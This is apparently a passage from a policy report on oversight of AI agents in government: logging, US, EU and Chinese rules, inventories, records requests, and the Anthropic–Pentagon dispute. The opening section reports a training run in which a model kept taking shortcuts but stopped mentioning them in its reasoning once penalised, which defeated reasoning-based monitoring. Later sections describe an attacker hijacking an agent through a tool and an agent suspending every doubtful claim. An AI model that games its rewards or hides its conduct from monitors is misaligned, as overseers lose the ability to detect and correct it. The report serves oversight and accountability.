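| Words associated with shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with shortcuts | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | Up from 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there were 1,260 at the end for every 1,000 at the start, and the number the model didn't mention rose from 112 to 459. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

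This was a small run that did not contribute to any released model, and Google did not intend the penalty. But about one in nine shortcuts was already missing from the reasoning text at the start, before the penalty had much effect.

Written reasoning is still useful, since it mentioned almost two thirds of the shortcuts at the end of the run. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), checking a model's reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than checking only its actions and outputs. But this may not hold equally for every model. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did about theirs. An agency that relies on reasoning to detect misbehaviour would have to test how well this works again whenever it changed models.

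The benefits agency should save the agent's reasoning and treat it as a lead. If the reasoning mentions a matching birthday, an analyst can check it in the original records. The list of rows will show that the agent read a neighbour's tax return even if the reasoning leaves it out. The analyst can also test whether a particular row affected the proposal by rerunning the case without it. This requires the saved prompt and the same model, so the agency may lose that option when its supplier retires the model.

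### The log as a store of sensitive data

A full log can become one of the most sensitive databases an agency has. If the nightly search reads the records of 2 million people and the log copies every row, the log could hold 30 copies of much of the platform's data after a month. It would also show whom the agency suspected of fraud and which employees had looked at whose records.

Logging each row's number and version instead of its contents reduces this risk, but then the agency has to keep the old versions. If it deletes the November 22 copy, entry 7731 may lead only to a corrected record, and nobody could see the version the agent read. The agency should therefore keep old copies for at least as long as people can appeal.

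Some text, such as caseworkers' requests and the model's reasoning, has no row number. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keeping this text in a separate store with encryption or strict access controls, and logging only its hash. Racioppi replaces sensitive values in tool calls with hashes that the agency can later match to the originals. An ordinary hash protects a claim number poorly, because a computer can quickly hash every possible number and look for a match. For identifiers, Shah and Kathrotia recommend a keyed hash, which nobody can test this way without the secret key.

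Separate storage also lets the agency delete data without breaking the chain. If a court orders the agency to delete an address, removing it from a chained entry would break the chain, but when the entry contains only a keyed hash, the agency can delete the address from the separate store and leave the entry unchanged.

The agency should record every search of the audit log, since a curious employee could learn as much from the log as from the platform. It should also exclude the log from *A*, the agent's scope. An agent that could search the log might tell a caseworker which neighbours were under investigation without opening any benefit records.

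## Rules and outside scrutiny

The benefits agency sets its own permissions, trains its own approvers and keeps its own log, so it can relax any of these safeguards. Outside scrutiny comes from bodies the agency does not control. They can rarely stop an agent during a run, but they can ask for the log afterwards, and some can order the agency to change what it does.

### Who can look and who can give orders

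For a US federal agency, the main outside bodies have these powers:

| Body | What it can see | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector general | Nearly all of its own department's records | Documents from contractors, but no changes at the agency |
| GAO | Federal agencies' records, which it can sue to obtain | No changes, only recommendations and reports to Congress |
| Courts | What the parties bring to a particular case | Disclosure, a halt to data sharing or the end of a programme |
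| Congress | Testimony and documents, by subpoena if the majority supports it | New laws and conditions on funding |
| The press | Published documents, leaks and interviews | Nothing directly, though reporters can sue for public records |
| Affected people | Their own records and any notice the agency sends | A review of their own case, where the law provides one |

The inspector general is a partial exception to the rule about command, because the office sits inside the department but runs its own investigations.

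Among outside overseers, auditors have the most access but the least power to order changes. TIGTA could examine the accounts on the IRS data platform but could only recommend fixes. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by December 2025 the IRS had carried out two of the 16 recommendations GAO had made in three earlier reports that covered IRS uses of AI.

Courts can issue orders, but they depend on the parties for information. In the Medicaid case, the judge could restrict the data that ICE received but had to rely on the government's account of where the copies were. A court also can't act until someone sues, and a pensioner who doesn't know that an agent proposed the suspension has no reason to ask for the agent's records.

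Legislators in the minority can request information but usually can't issue subpoenas. They can ask GAO to investigate, as two House members did with the IRS's use of AI. That audit ran from April 2024 to March 2026, long enough for a supplier to replace its model several times.

An appeal is faster but covers only one case. The pensioner on claim 48213 can get the $1,000 a month back, but the appeal won't reveal the 61 other suspensions with weak match scores unless someone at the agency looks for them. These bodies all depend on the agency's records, so a log that names only a service identity limits them as much as it limits the agency.

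### M-25-21 and high-impact AI

The main rule for AI in US civilian agencies is M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memorandum that the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued on April 3, 2025. It replaced a memorandum from the Biden administration. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, describes the new approach as more flexible and agency-driven.

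The memorandum imposes its strictest duties on "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. It presumes some uses are high-impact, including deciding whether someone remains eligible for benefits and detecting benefit fraud. A use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so adding a human approver does not remove the duties.

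M-25-21 does not bind state agencies. If the benefits agency were federal, its nightly search would need seven minimum practices:

| Required practice | At a federal version of the benefits agency |
|---|---|
| Testing before use | Run the search on cases whose answers staff already know |
| Impact assessment | Record the purpose, data quality, costs and effects on privacy, and have someone who did not build the agent review them |
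| Ongoing monitoring | Look for new errors after the model or the data changes |
| Training | Teach caseworkers how the agent tends to fail |
| Human oversight | Let caseworkers intervene, and keep paying people if the software fails |
| Remedies or appeals | Offer a timely human review to people whose payments stop |
| Feedback | Let caseworkers and pensioners report problems |

The agency must provide a fail-safe only "when practicable" and appeals only "when appropriate". The independent reviewer works for the same agency, so the review is an internal control. None of the seven practices requires the agency to log individual operations, and an outside body would need such a log to reconstruct an agent's run.

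Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to document that they followed the practices. They must stop any high-impact use that does not comply, but there are four main ways to avoid some or all of the duties:

- **A determination.** An official can conclude in writing that a presumed high-impact use does not meet the definition. Homeland Security took this view of ELITE, ICE's address-finding tool.
- **A pilot.** A small, temporary trial is exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies it. The agency must still apply the practices where practicable and let people opt out when possible.
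- **A waiver.** The chief AI officer can waive a practice that would increase risk overall or create an unacceptable impediment to critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to the budget office within 30 days and recertify it every year.
- **National security.** The memorandum does not cover AI that forms part of a national security system, and the intelligence agencies are exempt from the minimum practices.

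The first route depends heavily on the words "principal basis". The memorandum's list of presumed high-impact uses includes screening job applicants. In August 2026, the federal personnel office advised that AI supporting the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). A benefits agency could similarly argue that its agent only supports the caseworker. If the caseworker has 37 seconds for each case, the agent's proposal is in practice the principal basis for the decision, even if the agency records it as support.

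Agencies must publish a summary of each determination and waiver where the law permits, which gives outsiders something to challenge. But the memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a pensioner could not sue simply because the agency had skipped the testing. The pensioner would need to sue under another law, such as the Privacy Act.

The national security exclusion probably covers Agent Network, the Pentagon's targeting project, because the legal definition includes systems for commanding military forces. It probably does not cover an agent that helps a comptroller with routine accounts. Either way, the Pentagon does not have to list its individual AI uses. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* that the president signed a separate memorandum in June 2026 that pushes these agencies to adopt AI faster and work more closely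 with AI companies.

Agencies may lack the staff to comply even where the duties apply. In October 2026, an IT official at the Agriculture Department said cuts had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). M-25-21 requires oversight "suitable" for the use, which leaves agencies some choice about its form. A shortage of reviewers does not exempt an agency, but the agency could request a waiver on the ground that review would impede critical operations.

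### How the IRS applies it

On February 10, the IRS (2026) issued a policy that turns the memorandum into procedures. The policy adds to the list of presumed high-impact uses any AI that "informs or influences" whether a taxpayer is audited or which parts of a return the auditors examine. This wording is broader than "principal basis", but the final determination still depends on the narrower definition in M-25-21.

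The official who decides whether a use is high-impact is also accountable for its results. That person understands the work but has an interest in avoiding extra duties. The policy therefore has a separate team review any decision to overrule the presumption, and an internal board makes the final decision. Only the chief AI officer of the Treasury, the IRS's parent department, can grant a waiver.

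The policy forbids staff to use any generative AI output in government business unless a person has directly checked its accuracy. Violations can lead to dismissal. Read literally, this rule prohibits an agent from acting alone on taxpayers' accounts. It may also be hard to comply with, because an agent can read 40 rows and make several intermediate decisions before it produces an answer, and the policy does not specify how many of those steps a person must check.

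### European and Chinese rules

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classifies as high-risk any AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke essential benefits. It divides duties between the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider must design the system so that people can understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The Act also mentions automation bias. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

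Unlike M-25-21, the Act makes logging a separate duty. High-risk systems must record events automatically, and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. That may be too short for a pensioner who discovers a mistake after seven months, though other laws can require longer storage. The duty to record "events" also leaves room for dispute over whether the log must include every row an agent read.

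The Act can exempt systems from its high-risk category if they perform only narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, unless they profile people. An agent that assesses individual pensioners for possible fraud would probably be profiling them. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as benefits. Public authorities that already have a system in use by then have until August 2, 2030 to comply, unless its design changes significantly first. An agency that frequently changes its agent's model or tools could lose that extra time.

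China's October 2025 guidelines for language models in government put more emphasis than the US and European rules on who supplies the models. They encourage local governments to share centrally provided models and computing power instead of each building their own. Like the US and European rules, they provide for human review, treating the model as an assistant to officials. They also restrict the entry of secret or sensitive information. Central supply would give inspectors fewer systems to check, but a flaw in one shared model could affect many offices at once.

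### The joint guidance on agents

M-25-21 and the EU Act cover AI in general. The most specific official advice on agents is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which six cyber security agencies from five countries released on May 1, 2026. It is not binding. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners group the risks into five classes:

| Class | What can go wrong | At the benefits agency |
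|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than its task needs | The nightly search can also change bank details |
| Design and configuration | The system is insecure from the start | The software checks a caseworker's clearance once and never again |
| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in an unintended way, or an attacker misleads it | Told to reduce overpayments, the agent suspends every doubtful claim |
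| Structural | A failure spreads between connected agents and tools | A second agent treats the first one's wrong date of death as fact |
| Accountability | Nobody can establish what caused an action | Three systems log parts of one run under different numbers |

One scenario in the guidance involves several of these classes. An organisation lets an agent manage purchasing and gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. It reviews those permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Other agents gradually come to rely on the purchasing agent's output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool the purchasing agent uses and gains the agent's privileges through it. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert, and the audit log looks legitimate because every entry carries a trusted agent's name.

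A hash-chained log would not have helped, because nobody altered the entries. The organisation could have limited the damage by giving the agent read-only access to contracts, or by having a person approve each payment outside the agent's software. The guidance recommends that designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need approval, and that agents have no write access to logs.

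#### Whether current deployments follow the advice

The guidance's broadest recommendation is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Many of the agents on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal, probably qualify, since they draft meeting notes or checklists. They would no longer qualify if the Pentagon connected them to personnel records on the War Data Platform.

Agent Network does not qualify, because proposing military targets is risky and sensitive. The Pentagon made Agent Network a priority project in January 2026, before the guidance came out, and announced its launch in June. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, is one of the six agencies behind the guidance.

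Elsa, the FDA's assistant, is harder to classify. Searching for earlier submissions is a modest task, but the submissions can contain trade secrets, and the answers may affect which products reach patients. Ukraine's Diia.AI reads sensitive income data but can issue only a certificate that the person has requested. ELITE and ICE's tip-processing tool perform sensitive tasks, but they are not agents by their public descriptions, so the advice does not directly apply.

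The guidance also recommends controls for high-stakes actions, including approval by both several agents and a person. A defender of these deployments could argue that such controls would be unnecessary if nobody used agents for this work. The guidance suggests expanding an agent's access in phases, which could reasonably be read to mean that agencies should begin with low-risk tasks and justify each expansion with test results. The public descriptions of Elsa and Agent Network do not include such results.

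#### NIST's work on standards

Agencies have few settled, detailed standards to test an agent against. In February 2026 NIST, the US standards institute, started an initiative on AI agents that covers technical standards, shared protocols and security research. NIST also asked for comments on agent security and on how organisations should identify agents and authorise their actions. In May the joint guidance still described the relevant standards as immature and the available evaluation methods as incomplete.

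NIST's standards are generally voluntary. They become binding when a law, a contract or the budget office requires them, so even a finished standard would not by itself oblige the benefits agency to change anything.

### What inventories leave out

Outsiders can't examine an agent they don't know about, and public lists of government AI uses can be incomplete. US law requires most federal agencies to list their AI uses every year, and M-25-21 requires a public version. According to GAO, the IRS's internal inventory contained 126 active uses as of June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022. Of the 126, 65 were too sensitive for public reporting or exempt as research, leaving 61 that the public could learn about.

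IRS officials said the agency had contracted for several AI tools to help build criminal cases, but GAO found none of them in the internal inventory. GAO does not identify any of these tools as agents. More than a quarter of the inventory's entries lacked information on how the use would benefit the agency.

The IRS agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations, including one to make clear to staff that contracted tools and sensitive law-enforcement tools belong in the inventory. Staff cuts may slow the work, since one research group had lost 63 employees who worked on AI full-time or part-time. GAO mainly assessed the rules in force before February 2026, so its findings do not show how well the new policy works.

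Homeland Security's inspector general found that the department had also initially left 66 AI uses out of its inventory, including ICE's facial recognition system, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). The department later listed 238 uses in its 2025 inventory, 86 of them in law enforcement, and classified 35 of those as high-impact.

Even a complete inventory would omit most of the information needed to oversee an agent. An entry that describes "a tool for reviewing payments after death" doesn't show whether the tool uses a service identity, which databases it can search or whether it can stop a payment. Adding a few fields on query rights, action rights and approval would make the inventories much more useful.

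### Requests for records

People can also request documents under the Freedom of Information Act. On April 21, 2026, the watchdog group American Oversight sued five federal agencies for records about their use of Palantir's tools: the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the Department of Homeland Security, ICE, the IRS and the Social Security Administration. It wanted contracts, communications between senior officials and the company, and policies on sharing sensitive data with Palantir. According to the group, none of the agencies had produced records in response to its earlier requests.

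American Oversight is a party to the case and a critic of the administration, so its account gives only one side. The lack of records shows that people who make formal requests may not get answers to basic questions unless they can afford to go to court, but it doesn't show that the agencies misused any data. A court can order an agency to release existing records, but the Act doesn't require the agency to create a log it never kept.

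Agencies may not have to keep everything an agent produces. Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record. Whether a prompt, output or audit trail counts as a record depends on how it is used, for example whether the agency relied on it in a decision. Will (2026) reports in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* that use for "personal convenience" is exempt from the retention rules.

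A suspension at a federal benefits agency would almost certainly create a record because it stops someone's payment, but the searches that led to it are less certain to be kept. National Archives guidance allows agencies to destroy "intermediary" records once the later record that depends on them exists. If an agency put the agent's search results in that category, it could keep the decision and delete the evidence that explained it. The guidance lists five common uses of AI, such as summarising documents and drafting text, and none of them involves an agent that changes records. The National Archives says it may issue more guidance as new uses emerge.

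### The case for secrecy

Agencies have good reasons to withhold some details. If the IRS published the patterns that lead to an audit, people who cheat on their taxes could avoid them. A list of an agent's tools and approval rules would help someone write a prompt injection. Logs contain personal information about people who may have done nothing wrong, and details of military systems can reveal intelligence sources or plans.

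The reasons for withholding information justify keeping it from the public more often than from an auditor. Under its new policy, the IRS can keep especially sensitive uses in a separate database, but the business unit must declare how many such uses it has and make the database available for oversight. An inspector general can read a classified log without publishing it, and a court can examine documents privately.

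Secrecy also does not explain the gap that GAO found, because the public could not see the inventory that omitted the tools. The benefits agency could keep its fraud patterns secret and still publish the number of suspensions, the share successfully appealed and the kinds of records its agent may search, none of which would help someone hide a fraudulent claim.

### Whether a supplier may limit government use

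A supplier can also try to restrict what a government does with its model. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which makes Claude, tests how much a supplier can restrict. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

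The main arguments concern who should decide and what the technology can do:

| Question | The Pentagon's position | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limits? | The law and the military's leaders, with no veto for a supplier | A company may decline to sell its product for particular uses |
| Why are extra limits needed? | They are not, because the contract would allow only lawful uses | Claude is not reliable enough for lethal autonomy, and surveillance law did not anticipate AI |
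| What if the two sides disagree? | Continued reliance on a supplier it cannot trust is a security risk | The Pentagon can buy another model without penalising the company |

The Pentagon's first argument is strong. Voters can't remove a company's executives, and a commander shouldn't have to wonder during an operation whether a supplier will object. Anthropic accepted that the government makes military decisions, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Anthropic's argument about surveillance applies directly to joined databases. The company warned that Claude could collect more information about Americans than the user intended, much as the benefits agency's agent might read a neighbour's records while looking for a new address.

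In February and March 2026 the government ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and designated the company a supply-chain risk. It made two designations under different laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, and the courts have so far reached opposite results on them.

On August 27, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the judge wrote that the government had backed away from its claim that the company kept access to its models after deployment. The judge also noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

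On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems posed a national security risk (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that the secretary skipped the required notice (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on November 20, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to grant it.

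Neither ruling requires the government to accept a supplier's limits or a supplier to sell without them. The courts disagree about how severely the government may treat a company that refuses its terms. A harsh penalty could discourage other suppliers from asking for limits, even if they remain legally free to do so.

Limits set by a model's supplier would be a weak form of oversight. A California court found that Anthropic's restrictions were purely contractual. The company could not enforce them through the software or directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. A monitor in the government version of Claude recorded risk scores for prompts, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores. A limit on surveillance would therefore depend on the Pentagon's compliance, or on someone with access to its logs.
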